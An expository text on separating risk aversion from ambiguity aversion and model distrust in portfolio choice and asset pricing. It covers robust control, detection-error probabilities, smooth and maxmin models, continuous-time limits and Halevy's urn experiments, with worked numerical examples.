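Pathak (2002) works through the derivation in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*. The investor acts as if the risky asset's excess return, μ − r, were γ/(γ + ν) of what her trusted model implies, and then applies Merton's rule. If that model implies an excess return of 7% and σ is 20%, the following investors hold the same portfolio.

| Risk aversion γ | Distrust ν | Excess return she acts on | Share in the risky asset |
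|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7% | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 2% | 25% |

If the last investor trusted her model, she would hold 87.5%.

With power utility and γ = 2, her elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/2, so she saves differently from an expected-utility investor with γ = 7, whose elasticity is 1/7. But an Epstein–Zin investor can have risk aversion of 7 and an elasticity of 1/2, and this investor matches her in both saving and portfolio choice. Recursive utility was attractive because it separates risk aversion from intertemporal substitution, but that separation also means her saving cannot show whether she distrusts the model or is more risk averse.

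Maenhout obtains the simple sum by letting the penalty weight change in proportion to the investor's value. With a fixed weight and γ > 1, her doubts would fade as she became richer, because the same percentage loss would reduce her utility by less. Pathak objects that this adjustment has no foundation in a theory of choice. The adjusted weight can no longer be interpreted as the shadow price of a limit on relative entropy, which is the interpretation that connects a fixed weight to the maxmin model. Skiadas treats the adjustment as a natural generalisation and shows that the match with recursive utility survives it. Pathak doesn't dispute the match, but argues that matching a form of recursive utility does not make the preferences a theory of ambiguity.

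An economist can still set γ and ν separately, and each setting describes different attitudes toward risk and model uncertainty. But in this market, nobody could estimate the two parameters separately from data on portfolios and savings, however long the record.

### Bets with known odds

The obvious remedy is to offer the investor gambles with known odds. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gains or loses 10% of her wealth. She would give up 1.0% of her wealth to avoid the flip if γ = 2, and 3.3% if γ = 7. We can therefore infer γ from the amount she would give up, and then infer ν from her portfolio.

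Strzalecki measures u and θ this way with Ellsberg's urns, and the method depends on the Anscombe–Aumann framework. Savage's framework has no lotteries with known odds, so a multiplier agent there is an expected-utility maximiser and cannot make Ellsberg's choices. The remedy therefore works by letting an observer see more choices.

In a laboratory, the remedy works if subjects believe the coin is fair and apply the same u to coins and shares. Markets offer few gambles with agreed odds, so an economist who studies share prices has to get γ from other evidence. Robert Lucas did this informally in 2003, in a passage that QuantEcon quotes. He objected to explanations of share returns that need risk aversion of 50 or 100, because nobody had found such values in individual portfolios, insurance deductibles, the pay of workers with risky earnings or the revenue from state lotteries.

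### Several sources of uncertainty

Risk aversion and distrust of the model can also be told apart when an investor trusts some of her models more than others. Suppose the investor with γ = 2 can also buy a foreign asset, whose returns have the same mean and standard deviation as the home asset's but are independent of them. She fully trusts her model of the home asset but distrusts her model of the foreign one, with ν = 5. Relative entropy adds up across independent sources of risk, so each source can have its own penalty, as in work by Uppal and Wang that Pathak discusses. She puts 87.5% of her wealth in the home asset and 25% in the foreign one, borrowing the extra 12.5%. An investor with a single coefficient of risk aversion and no distrust would hold equal amounts of both. Pathak argues that distrust looks like extra risk aversion only because Maenhout's investor has a single risky asset.

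This remedy does not identify γ on its own. An observer can infer totals of 2 and 7 from the two holdings, so he learns that she distrusts the foreign model more, by 5. But an investor with γ = 1 and distrust of 1 and 6 would hold the same portfolio. To find γ, he needs at least one source that he knows she trusts completely, like the coin above. A rival explanation involves no ambiguity. Someone with γ = 2 who simply believes that the foreign excess return is 2% holds the same 25%. QuantEcon's lecture includes such an agent, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who has adopted the pessimistic law as her belief.

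### A list of models with its own penalty

Giving the list of models its own parameter, as in the smooth model or the version with penalties λ and ξ, solves part of the problem.

In the two-model example, the agent with γ = 0.1 and η = 0.5 valued the payoff at 6.68. An ambiguity-neutral agent with γ = η = 0.204 gives the same value, so an observer cannot distinguish the two agents from that valuation alone. They value a payoff known to be normal with mean 8 and variance 9 differently. The ambiguity-averse agent values it at 7.55 and the neutral one at 7.08, because the neutral agent's caution was mostly about risk within the models. An observer can therefore separate γ from η by comparing valuations of payoffs with different amounts of uncertainty within and across models, provided the observer knows how much of each kind a payoff has.

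They do not separate γ from fear that each model is wrong. A risk-neutral agent with λ = 10 and ξ = 2 also values the two payoffs at 6.68 and 7.55. The extra penalty separates only doubt about the list of models from everything else. The adjustment for that doubt also has two interpretations. *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (2010) notes that it can come from a minimisation over probability laws, although Thomas Tallarini had interpreted such adjustments as enhanced risk aversion.

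### How much doubt is plausible?

Tallarini's 2000 paper is the best-known case in which the results can be read as either risk aversion or distrust of the model. In the postwar US data that QuantEcon uses, shares earned 1.95 percentage points a quarter more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 7.67 points. The ratio of these figures, the *Sharpe ratio*, is 0.254. No asset's Sharpe ratio can exceed the standard deviation of the stochastic discount factor divided by its mean, a limit known as the Hansen–Jagannathan bound. If consumption growth is random around a constant mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5% a quarter, the limit is roughly γ × 0.005, so γ must be about 50 to allow the Sharpe ratio in the data.

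With discounted expected utility, γ = 50 also means an extreme dislike of uneven consumption, and the implied safe interest rate is about 25% a quarter, compared with an actual rate of 0.32%. Tallarini avoided this by using recursive utility with ρ = 1, which lowers the rate to about 0.9%, but he still needed γ = 50. Someone that risk averse would give up 8.7% of her wealth to avoid the coin flip, on which she could lose at most 10%.

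Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, reinterpret Tallarini's agent as a person with logarithmic utility who doubts her model of consumption growth. The mapping above gives her a penalty weight of 4.08. She acts as if mean growth were 0.37% a quarter instead of the 0.495% in that model.

To judge whether this is a reasonable fear, Barillas and colleagues use the *detection-error probability*. Imagine a statistician who has 235 quarters of data and knows that either the trusted model or the worst-case model generated them. He picks whichever makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance that he picks the wrong one, averaged over the two cases. It is 50% if the models are identical and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart. When the worst case moves the mean by |w| standard deviations a quarter, the probability over T quarters is

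Φ(−|w|√T/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the model of consumption growth used here, |w| = 0.005(γ − 1). The table gives results from QuantEcon's formulas. Its third column gives the gap between trusted and worst-case mean growth in standard errors, the usual measure of the imprecision of an estimated mean.

| Detection-error probability | Equivalent γ | Gap in mean growth, in standard errors | Highest possible Sharpe ratio |
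|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 34 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 44 | 3.3 | 0.22 |
| 3% | 50 | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 62 | 4.7 | 0.32 |

If a test on the data would pick the wrong model 10% of the time, the agent's doubts about her model account for about two thirds of the observed Sharpe ratio. She behaves as if her risk aversion γ were 34, when it is actually 1. A modest change in the growth rate is enough to produce this effect, which supports the conclusion of Barillas and colleagues that plausible error probabilities bring prices close to the bound.

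It is more debatable whether the doubt is moderate. QuantEcon argues that the feared growth rates lie inside or near the usual confidence band of two standard errors around the estimate. This is right at an error probability of 20%, but at 10% the feared rate is 2.6 standard errors away, and matching Tallarini's risk aversion of 50 requires 3.8. An agent who insured herself against a rate that far from the estimate, after seeing all the data, would be very cautious. Bidder and Dew-Becker (2014) also limit the agent's pessimism to what is statistically plausible, but their worst case always includes long-run risks, which are lasting changes in growth. Their model matches the main facts about asset prices with risk aversion of 4.7.

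Risk aversion of γ = 50 with full trust in the model fits prices exactly as well as γ = 1 with doubts about the model, and QuantEcon states that price data alone cannot distinguish the two. Detection-error probabilities do not identify anyone's preferences either, but they give the doubt reading a test of plausibility that the risk reading fails. They limit how much of a premium an economist can reasonably attribute to distrust, though the limit depends on the chosen cut-off and the length of the data record.

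The choice of reading matters for policy even if the prices are the same. At an error probability of 10%, QuantEcon calculates that the agent would give up about 8.9% of her consumption for a smooth path and no doubts about the model. On the risk reading, she would give up all of this to remove fluctuations. On the doubt reading, removing fluctuations with known odds is worth only 0.25% of consumption, and nearly all the rest is the value of knowing the right model.

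### What changes with the environment

A sceptic can reply that the reinterpretation yields no new predictions, since relabelling 49 of Tallarini's 50 points of risk aversion as doubt leaves every price unchanged. Epstein and Schneider make a broader version of this point about multiplier preferences and the smooth model. They argue that, with standard specifications, both often explain the same qualitative behaviour as expected utility and reinterpret it with more appealing numbers.

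The reply is correct as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, predictions depend on what the economist assumes will stay fixed. Suppose the volatility of consumption growth doubles to 1% a quarter. With γ fixed at 50, the highest possible Sharpe ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.53. It also rises to 0.53 if the agent distrusts the model and her penalty weight stays at 4.08, since the two agents still cannot be told apart. But if her detection-error probability stays at 3%, the ratio rises only to 0.26. In that case she guards against models that are equally hard to reject in both environments, so her penalty weight has to change.

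In Tallarini's second model, consumption returns to a steady trend after a shock. Shocks therefore do less lasting damage, and the model needs higher risk aversion (γ) to produce the same Sharpe ratio. QuantEcon puts the required γ at about 75, but its own formulas imply about 245. People's risk aversion should not depend on which model of consumption an economist prefers. Barillas and colleagues favour fixing the detection-error probability instead, because the two models then produce almost identical prices.

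However, an agent with a fixed error probability no longer has multiplier preferences. In these models she has a fixed limit on relative entropy, which makes her a kind of maxmin agent. For any one consumption plan, some penalty weight gives her the same worst case as a multiplier agent, but Pathak notes that no single weight makes the two agents rank all plans alike. The new prediction therefore comes from assuming a fixed limit, not from the entropy penalty alone.

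Portfolios show the same difference. Suppose Maenhout's investor has γ = 2 and ν = 5, while a second investor also has γ = 2 but limits relative entropy at each moment, so that she always subtracts 5 percentage points from the excess return. Both hold 25% in the risky asset when the trusted excess return is 7%. If it rises to 10%, Maenhout's investor holds 36% and the second holds 63%. If it falls to 4%, Maenhout's investor still holds 14%, like any investor with risk aversion of 7, while the second stays out of the market. Epstein and Schneider emphasise that the maxmin model explains this kind of abstention and expected utility does not.

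Maenhout stresses that the effective risk aversion of an investor who doubts her model is specific to her environment, unlike risk aversion under standard recursive preferences. An estimate of γ + ν from one market may therefore be a poor guide to another, even if it fits the first perfectly. Environments also change within a single dataset. In Kleshchelski and Vincent's model, for example, time-varying volatility interacts with the fear of misspecification to produce an equity premium with a realistic level and volatility.

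The effects of doubt about how returns evolve can be harder to mimic by adding a single number to risk aversion, γ, because what investors fear can depend on γ. Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023), in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*, study investors whose trusted model has independent returns. Investors with γ > 1 want to hedge against bad returns over time, so they fear that returns persist, which would make hedging impossible. Those with γ < 1 prefer to speculate, so they fear that returns revert to their mean. An investor with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) does neither, and fear of misspecification leaves her portfolio unchanged.

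## How each attitude enters an asset price

In the two-model example, one person values the whole payoff at 6.68. A market price depends instead on how much investors value a little more of the payoff, given everything they already hold. Economists usually model the whole market as one *representative investor*, who must be content to hold every asset at the going prices. Her preferences then determine the stochastic discount factor M.

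### Three factors

Suppose an investor with the three-parameter preferences gets slightly more consumption tomorrow, after one particular shock and under one particular model m. This raises tomorrow's value Uₜ₊₁, which raises the certainty equivalent under that model, CEₘ. That raises the overall certainty equivalent Rₜ, and so the value today. Multiplying these effects and dividing by the value of extra consumption today gives the discount factor that Ju and Miao derive:

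M = β(Cₜ₊₁/Cₜ)^(−ρ) × (Uₜ₊₁/Rₜ)^(ρ−γ) × (CEₘ/Rₜ)^(γ−η).

- The *consumption factor*, β(Cₜ₊₁/Cₜ)^(−ρ), is high when consumption has fallen. It is the only factor left when ρ = γ = η.
- The *risk factor*, (Uₜ₊₁/Rₜ)^(ρ−γ), depends on how tomorrow turns out compared with its certainty equivalent. If γ > ρ, it exceeds one after a disappointing outcome.
- The *ambiguity factor*, (CEₘ/Rₜ)^(γ−η), depends on how good the model is, whatever happens under it. If η > γ, it exceeds one for a bad model. It disappears when η = γ.

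The earlier investor, with β = 0.9, ρ = 0.5, γ = 2 and η = 8, consumes 9 today and then either 12 or 4 forever. Her certainty equivalents are 8 under the good model, 4.8 under the bad one and 5.28 overall.

| Consumption tomorrow | Model | Probability | Consumption factor | Risk factor | Ambiguity factor | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | good | 3/8 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 12 | bad | 1/8 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.40 |
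| 4 | good | 1/8 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 4 | bad | 3/8 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.77 | 3.62 |

Ordinary assets don't pay according to which model is right, so their prices depend on the average of M over the models, given what investors observe. After investors observe consumption of 12, the good model has a probability of 3/4 and the ambiguity factor averages 0.50. After they observe consumption of 4, the factor averages 1.35. Ambiguity aversion therefore lowers the price of an asset that pays less in outcomes that raise the probability of the bad model.

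In Ju and Miao's economy, the hidden state is a boom or a recession. Shares do badly in recessions, when the ambiguity factor is high, so investors demand a higher return on them. The ratio of M's standard deviation to its mean is the upper limit on Sharpe ratios. This ratio is 0.60 with γ = 2 and η = 8.864, but only 0.09 with η = γ, which removes the ambiguity factor. The ambiguity factor therefore accounts for most of the maximum Sharpe ratio that shares can have.

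These factors are hard to measure directly because nobody observes Uₜ₊₁. Ju and Miao show that the ratio of wealth to consumption can replace it, but wealth here includes the claim to all future consumption, which has no market price.

The risk and ambiguity factors tilt probabilities and, unless ρ = 1, generally also change the price of a sure payment. In the example, their product averages 1.09, which raises that price. If ρ = 1, the product averages one, and the investor prices assets as if she had logarithmic utility and pessimistic beliefs. But wealth is then a constant multiple of consumption, which Ju and Miao reject on empirical grounds.

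### Why the premia do not add up

An asset that pays tomorrow's consumption once pays 12 or 4 with equal overall probability. Dividing its price by the price of one sure unit tomorrow removes the effect of interest. With all three factors, the result is 4.32, a discount of 3.68 from the average payoff of 8. We might try to attribute part of this discount to each factor.

| Factors in M | Relative price | Discount |
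|---|---|---|
| Consumption only | 6.93 | 1.07 |
| Risk only | 5.29 | 2.71 |
| Ambiguity only | 6.18 | 1.82 |
| Consumption and risk | 4.80 | 3.20 |
| All three | 4.32 | 3.68 |

The three separate discounts add up to 5.60, which would make the asset worth 2.40 even though it never pays less than 4. The contribution of ambiguity aversion also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 1.82 if the ambiguity factor comes first and 0.48 if it comes last. The ambiguity premium as defined earlier is 0.48, because comparing the investor with an ambiguity-neutral one who has the same γ amounts to putting the ambiguity factor last. This order is a convention, and it makes the premium look small because the other two factors have already pushed the price close to its floor.

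The trouble comes from multiplication. An asset's expected excess return is minus the covariance of its return with M, divided by the mean of M. Write each factor, relative to its mean, as one plus a deviation. Then

(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc.

The terms a, b and c each contribute a covariance with the return, and these contributions add up. The products of these terms cannot be attributed to any single attitude, but they are negligible if the deviations are small, so separate premia may be possible for small risks.

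### The approximation for small risks

In the Arrow–Pratt approximation, the risk premium for a small gamble is half its variance times the coefficient of risk aversion. *Alpha as ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2013) extends this approximation to the smooth model. Let w be current wealth, and let the gamble have mean μₘ and variance σₘ² under model m.

1. Within each model, Arrow–Pratt gives CEₘ ≈ w + μₘ − γσₘ²/2.
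2. Applying it again across models gives V ≈ (average of CEₘ) − η Var(CEₘ)/2.
3. The certainty equivalents differ across models because of both μₘ and σₘ². For a small gamble the variances are much smaller than the means, so Var(CEₘ) ≈ Var(μₘ).

With μ̄ for the average mean, the result is

V ≈ w + μ̄ − (γ/2) × (average of σₘ²) − (η/2) × Var(μₘ).

The coefficients are −u″/u′ and −v″/v′ at wealth w. They are constant when u and v are exponential, and equal the relative coefficients divided by w when u and v are power functions.

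This is the shortcut used earlier for the two-model example, which worked well at η = 0.1 but overshot at η = 0.5. To see where the error comes from, expand the exact model-risk premium:

(1/η) ln cosh(ηΔ/2) = ηΔ²/8 − η³Δ⁴/192 + …

The first term is the approximation, and the second is about (ηΔ)²/24 of it. Whether a risk counts as small therefore depends on ηΔ, the product of the aversion coefficient and the model gap. The error stays below 1% when ηΔ is below about 0.5. At η = 0.1 the product is 0.4, which is within that range. At η = 0.5 it is 2, and the formula gives an error of 17% of the estimate, compared with an actual error of 13%.

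Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino apply the approximation to an investor who can hold a safe asset, a risky asset whose odds she knows, and an ambiguous asset. What matters for the ambiguous asset is its *alpha*, the average excess return it earns beyond what its co-movement with the risky asset would justify. Maximising the approximate value gives

share in the ambiguous asset = alpha / (γ × within + η × between),

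where "within" is the average variance under the models that the risky asset cannot hedge, and "between" is the variance of the models' means. If alpha is zero, she holds none of the asset, and η makes no difference.

Suppose alpha is 2%, the within-model variance is 0.02, the between-model variance is 0.01, and the relative coefficients are γ = 2 and η = 8. The investor puts 16.7% of her wealth in the ambiguous asset, whereas an ambiguity-neutral investor with the same γ would put in 33.3%. If the asset's supply requires her to hold 16.7% of her wealth in it, its price must fall until alpha is 2%. Of this, 0.67 percentage points compensate her for risk and 1.33 for model uncertainty. An ambiguity-neutral investor would require only 0.33 for model uncertainty on the same holding, so the ambiguity premium is 1.00. These components sum to alpha, regardless of the order in which they are calculated.

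### When the periods get shorter

Shortening the period makes risks small. Over an interval of length h, a payoff that builds up steadily has mean μₘh and variance σₘ²h under model m. The average variance within models is therefore proportional to h, while the variance of the means across models, h²Var(μₘ), is proportional to h². As h shrinks, per unit of time, the charge for variance within models stays the same, but the charge for differences between models goes to zero.

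An example in Hansen and Miao (2018), *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, can be adapted to the payoff used here to extend this analysis to an investor who learns. She receives the payoff after a year but watches it accumulate, with a variance of 9 per year and an unknown mean. Instead of the two models, she has a bell-shaped belief about the mean, centred on 8 and with variance 4, as before. Both utilities are exponential, with γ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. She updates her belief and applies the recursion at the end of every interval.

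| Length of interval | Ambiguity premium, η fixed | Ambiguity premium, η − γ multiplied by 1/h |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Quarter | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Month | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Week | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Day | 0.003 | 0.98 |

With η fixed, the ambiguity premium nearly disappears when she revalues the payoff every day. Her total discount falls to 0.65, which is γ/2 times the full variance of 13 and the same discount an ambiguity-neutral investor would require. This is still more than the 0.45 she would require for risk if she knew the mean. She is as unsure about the mean as before, but she now learns about it through a long series of small surprises, revising her estimate after each one. Almost all of each surprise is random under any given model, so she treats it as risk.

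Skiadas (2013), in *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility*, proves the general result for news that arrives continuously, as a Brownian motion, and for news that arrives in sudden jumps at random times, as a Poisson process. In both cases, the smooth certainty equivalent over a short interval is approximately an expected-utility one, so in continuous time the investor has ordinary Kreps–Porteus preferences. On this view, the smooth model itself makes the separate effect of ambiguity aversion disappear, leaving only risk aversion once investors can adjust their plans often enough.

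Skiadas reaches a similar conclusion for smooth penalties on departures from one trusted law, but only when the news is Brownian. Such a penalty acts like additional risk aversion, so it does have an effect. Its shape matters little for Brownian news because the shocks over a short interval are tiny, and only the penalty's curvature near zero matters. That is also why the Gini and entropy penalties agreed for small gaps between models. As the interval shrinks, jumps become rarer but not smaller, so with Poisson news an expected-utility certainty equivalent can match the penalised one only if the penalty is relative entropy.

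In applied work, η therefore has no meaning without a period length. With η = 0.5, a yearly model gives an ambiguity premium of 0.80, while a monthly model with the same payoff and beliefs gives 0.08. An economist who used this η in the monthly model might conclude that ambiguity is unimportant.

The result also requires information to arrive gradually. If the investor learned nothing until a single announcement at the end of the year, all her doubt about the mean would matter in one step. The ambiguity premium would again be close to 0.80, no matter how often she could trade before the announcement.

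### Should aversion depend on the length of the period?

Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and ambiguity in continuous time*, propose adjusting the penalty on doubts about hidden states as the period shrinks, so that the ambiguity premium does not vanish. They use statistical detection theory to guide the adjustment. Hansen and Miao explain the problem in terms of relative entropy. A given change in the models' probabilities has the same relative entropy over an interval of any length, but it has less effect on a payoff that accumulates over a shorter interval.

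In the version with two models, lowering the weight on the good model from 0.50 to 0.12 gives a relative entropy of 0.33. At η = 0.5, the penalty is twice that, or 0.65. Over a year, the change lowers the expected payoff by 1.52, which is more than the penalty, so a pessimist would make it. Over a day, the reduction is only 0.004, so a pessimist would not make the change if the penalty stayed at 0.65. Hansen and Miao therefore shrink the penalty in proportion to the period length h, which is equivalent to setting the coefficient of ambiguity aversion to ψ/h for some constant ψ.

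With this adjustment, the change in value over a short interval, per unit of time, has the certainty equivalent

−(1/ψ) ln Σ πₘ exp(−ψνₘ) − γs²/2.

Here νₘ is the expected growth rate of the investor's value under model m, and s is its volatility. The expression with ψ is the exponential certainty equivalent from the one-period example, now applied to growth rates. Aversion to risk and aversion to model uncertainty enter as separate terms that add up exactly. Neutrality now corresponds to ψ = 0, because any fixed η, including η = γ, makes the ambiguity term a plain average in the limit. (The last column of the table above rescales only the excess η − γ, so that a neutral investor stays neutral at every interval.)

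The ratio ψ/h becomes infinite as the time interval h goes to zero, but Hansen and Miao think this does not imply an unreasonable, infinite aversion to ambiguity. They compare ψ to a discount rate, which stays fixed as the interval shrinks. Someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 has a daily factor of 0.9997, and the factor approaches one over ever shorter intervals, but she is no more patient than before.

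The comparison is only partly convincing. A discount factor applies to a stretch of time by definition, whereas in the smooth model η is treated as a taste that an experimenter could measure with a bet on an urn. Such a bet has no natural period, so it is unclear how to convert the result into ψ. Hansen and Miao concede that no method carries the parameter perfectly from one interval to another, and the table supports this, since the rescaled premium still drifts from 0.80 to 0.98. However, holding η fixed is also a choice, and it oddly makes the same person's ambiguity premium depend on how finely an economist divides the year.

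*Continuous-time smooth ambiguity preferences* (Suzuki 2018) keeps the attitude toward model uncertainty fixed in a different way. The investor takes a plain average of the certainty equivalents across models but distorts the models' probabilities. For example, if she always lowers the good model's weight from 0.5 to 0.4, her valuation over an interval of length h falls by 0.1 times the gap between the two models' certainty equivalents. That gap is proportional to h, so the reduction per unit of time does not vanish as h shrinks to zero.

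### Smaller stakes or shorter periods

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2011) show in *Does Uncertainty Vanish in the Small?* that whether the ambiguity premium disappears for small uncertainties in the smooth model depends on how the uncertainty becomes small.

Suppose a bet wins or loses 0.10, and one model puts the chance of winning at 0.4 while another puts it at 0.6. Their mean payoffs are −0.02 and 0.02, so the variance of the means is 0.0004 and the variance within each model is 0.0096, a ratio of 1 to 24. If the stake falls to 0.01 and the chances stay the same, both variances fall by a factor of 100 and the ratio does not change. Risk and model uncertainty both have a *second-order* effect, meaning that the premium shrinks with the square of the stake, so neither comes to dominate as the stake gets smaller.

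If the period is instead one hundredth as long, with the same drift and volatility, the stake again falls to 0.01, but the means fall to −0.0002 and 0.0002, so the chances of winning become 0.49 and 0.51. The ratio of the variances is now about 1 to 2,500. The premium for model uncertainty becomes negligible because the two models are nearly the same, not because the bet is small. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino attribute Skiadas's finding to this convergence, at least in a static setting comparable to theirs.

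They also describe the opposite extreme, in which each model assigns probability one to a single outcome and the only uncertainty is which model is correct. All the variance then comes from differences between the models, and γ has no effect on the approximate value, however small the bet becomes.

### A premium that survives

The maxmin model gives a different result even when the models merge. Chen and Epstein (2002), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, study an investor who considers a set of probability laws and fears the worst of them at every moment. Epstein and Ji (2013), in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, use urns to explain an important special case.

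At each step of length h, someone draws a ball from a new urn. A red ball moves the economy up by √h and a green one moves it down by √h. The investor knows only that the share of red balls lies between ½ − ½κ√h and ½ + ½κ√h, where κ measures the ambiguity. The mean of each step then lies between −κh and κh, and the variance is h except for a negligible remainder. With κ = 0.1 and 250 steps a year, the share of red balls lies between 49.7% and 50.3%. Because each urn is new, she may learn nothing about the next one from earlier draws.

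These models converge as h shrinks, as they do for the smooth investor. A maxmin investor subtracts the full shortfall of the worst mean, which is proportional to h, as is the deduction for risk. A smooth investor with a fixed η makes a deduction for the variance of the means, which is proportional to h² and so becomes negligible relative to the deduction for risk.

Suppose consumption has a constant expected growth rate and a constant volatility s꜀ > 0, and asset i has volatility sᵢ and responds to the same shock. Under the worst law, its expected return is lower by κsᵢ. The investor prices it as if that law were true, so what remains must equal the usual compensation for risk, γsᵢs꜀. Chen and Epstein's formula follows:

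expected excess return = γsᵢs꜀ + κsᵢ.

The first term is the risk premium and the second is the ambiguity premium. With several sources of shocks, each has its own κ, and the two terms become sums over the sources. If the growth rate and volatility of consumption vary over time, the risk premium takes the longer form familiar from Epstein–Zin preferences,

[(1 − γ)ρ sᵢ·s꜀ + (γ − ρ) sᵢ·s_W]/(1 − ρ),

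where s_W is the volatility of total wealth and the dots denote products summed over the shocks. The ambiguity premium is still a separate term. Chen and Epstein remark that this split is not apparent in the discrete-time version of the model. In continuous time, the products that spoiled the earlier sum vanish, because over an instant every factor deviates only slightly from its mean.

Suppose γ = 2, κ = 0.1, and the asset has a volatility of 16%. If consumption has a volatility of 2%, the risk premium is 0.64% a year and the ambiguity premium is 1.6%. If the volatility of consumption falls to 1%, the risk premium halves and the ambiguity premium stays the same. Ambiguity aversion can therefore help explain the high return on shares, which is hard to explain by risk aversion because consumption is so smooth.

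For a claim to consumption itself, sᵢ = s꜀, and the premium is γs꜀² for risk plus κs꜀ for ambiguity. Halving volatility divides the risk premium by four but the ambiguity premium only by two. The ambiguity premium is a *first-order* effect, meaning that it shrinks in proportion to volatility. It is larger than the risk premium whenever volatility is below κ/γ, which is 5% with these numbers.

The parameters can also be changed one at a time. Chen and Epstein prove that raising κ makes the investor more ambiguity averse without changing her risk aversion. Raising γ makes her more risk averse, provided that no source she trusted becomes ambiguous. As with Epstein's definition of ambiguity aversion, one cannot compare investors who differ in both attitudes.

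The formula calculates expected returns under the reference law, which is assumed to be true. As in the portfolio examples, an investor who simply believed the worst-case law would produce the same prices, and κsᵢ would then be an error in her forecast rather than a premium. Chen and Epstein reply that this equivalence holds only within a single market equilibrium.

### Prices at which nobody trades

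First-order aversion also affects whether an investor who owns none of an asset will trade it at a given price. In the earlier example, the two models have means of 10 and 6 and are equally likely, and the interest rate is zero. Risk is negligible for a very small holding. A smooth investor, whatever her γ and η, buys a little at any price below 8 and sells a little short at any price above 8. Epstein and Schneider call such agents locally risk neutral and note that multiplier preferences have the same property. A maxmin investor who takes both models seriously does not trade at prices between 6 and 10. She buys only below 6, because she fears the bad model, and sells short only above 10, because she then fears the good one.

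*First-Order and Second-Order Ambiguity Aversion*, a paper in *Management Science*, draws this contrast without assuming a particular formula for preferences. An agent with second-order aversion takes some exposure to an ambiguous prospect exactly when a subjective belief gives it a positive expected outcome, while an agent with first-order aversion may do best to take none even then.

If the asset is in very small supply, smooth investors with no other holdings will pay almost 8 for it, however ambiguity averse they are, while maxmin investors will pay no more than 6. Maxmin preferences, unlike the smooth model with a fixed η, can therefore produce an ambiguity premium on an asset that hardly affects anyone's consumption.

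In Chen and Epstein's formula, the ambiguity premium depends on the sign, but not the size, of the investor's exposure to a shock. If the exposure changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the worst-case model switches from a lower mean for the shock to a higher one, and the premium jumps even though nothing else in the economy has changed abruptly.

### Doubts about volatility

Chen and Epstein's investor is unsure only about average growth. They require the same events to be possible under every probability law she considers. In continuous time, this means every law must imply the same volatility, since anyone who watches a path continuously can calculate its volatility.

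Epstein and Ji drop the requirement because past volatility may be a poor guide to the future. Their urn for this case holds 100 balls, with equal numbers of red and green and up to 20 yellow. A yellow ball means no movement. The mean is known to be zero, but the variance per unit of time can be anything from 0.8 to 1. A risk-averse maxmin investor acts as if the variance were 1.

Risk aversion and aversion to model uncertainty are now harder to price separately. Suppose the reference variance is 0.9 and the investor's value moves one for one with the shock. Risk lowers her value by 0.9γ/2 per unit of time, and her doubt about the variance lowers it by a further 0.1γ/2. This ambiguity premium survives in continuous time, but it is proportional to her risk aversion γ, so a risk-neutral investor would not ask for it, however much she distrusted her estimate of volatility.

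Peter Hansen's *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting* (2021) replaces the fixed range with an entropy penalty on probability laws that keep the mean unchanged. In his portfolio example, the investor's worst case has a higher variance than her reference law, so she holds less of the risky asset. But she always holds some of it when its expected excess return is positive, because even a much higher variance is harmless when the position is very small.

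## How large the two attitudes are in experiments and markets

How much of a price reflects distrust of the models depends on γ and η, and no theory fixes either number. Some researchers measure them by asking people to price bets on urns. Others look for the values that let a model economy reproduce the history of share prices. Both methods usually give an η above γ, which means more aversion to model uncertainty than to risk, but the size of the gap differs widely between them. The urn experiments also cast doubt on whether a second utility function describes most people.

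### Halevy's four urns

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) had subjects at the University of British Columbia bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns. Every urn held ten balls, each red or black.

- Urn 1 held five of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mix.
- For Urn 3, a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, set the number of red balls.
- For Urn 4, a draw from two tickets made the balls all red or all black.

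Urns 1, 3 and 4 all offer a known chance of one half. Urns 3 and 4 are *compound lotteries*, in which one draw with known odds decides the odds of the next. Someone who *reduces* the lotteries by multiplying the probabilities correctly will price the three urns alike.

Subjects stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They then received a random offer, sold at that offer if it exceeded their price, and otherwise played the bet. Under this rule, an expected-utility maximizer does best to state their true certainty equivalent. In the first round, 104 subjects could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in the second, 38 others could win 20. The average prices were as follows.

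| Prize | Urn 1 (half and half) | Urn 2 (unknown) | Urn 3 (eleven tickets) | Urn 4 (two tickets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| $20 | 8.37 | 6.66 | 7.25 | 7.74 |

The gap between the prices of Urns 1 and 2 is the ambiguity premium. But subjects also priced Urn 3 below Urn 1, even though its odds are known. In the 20-dollar round, the discount on Urn 3 was 1.12 dollars, about two thirds of the 1.70-dollar discount on Urn 2, whose odds are unknown.

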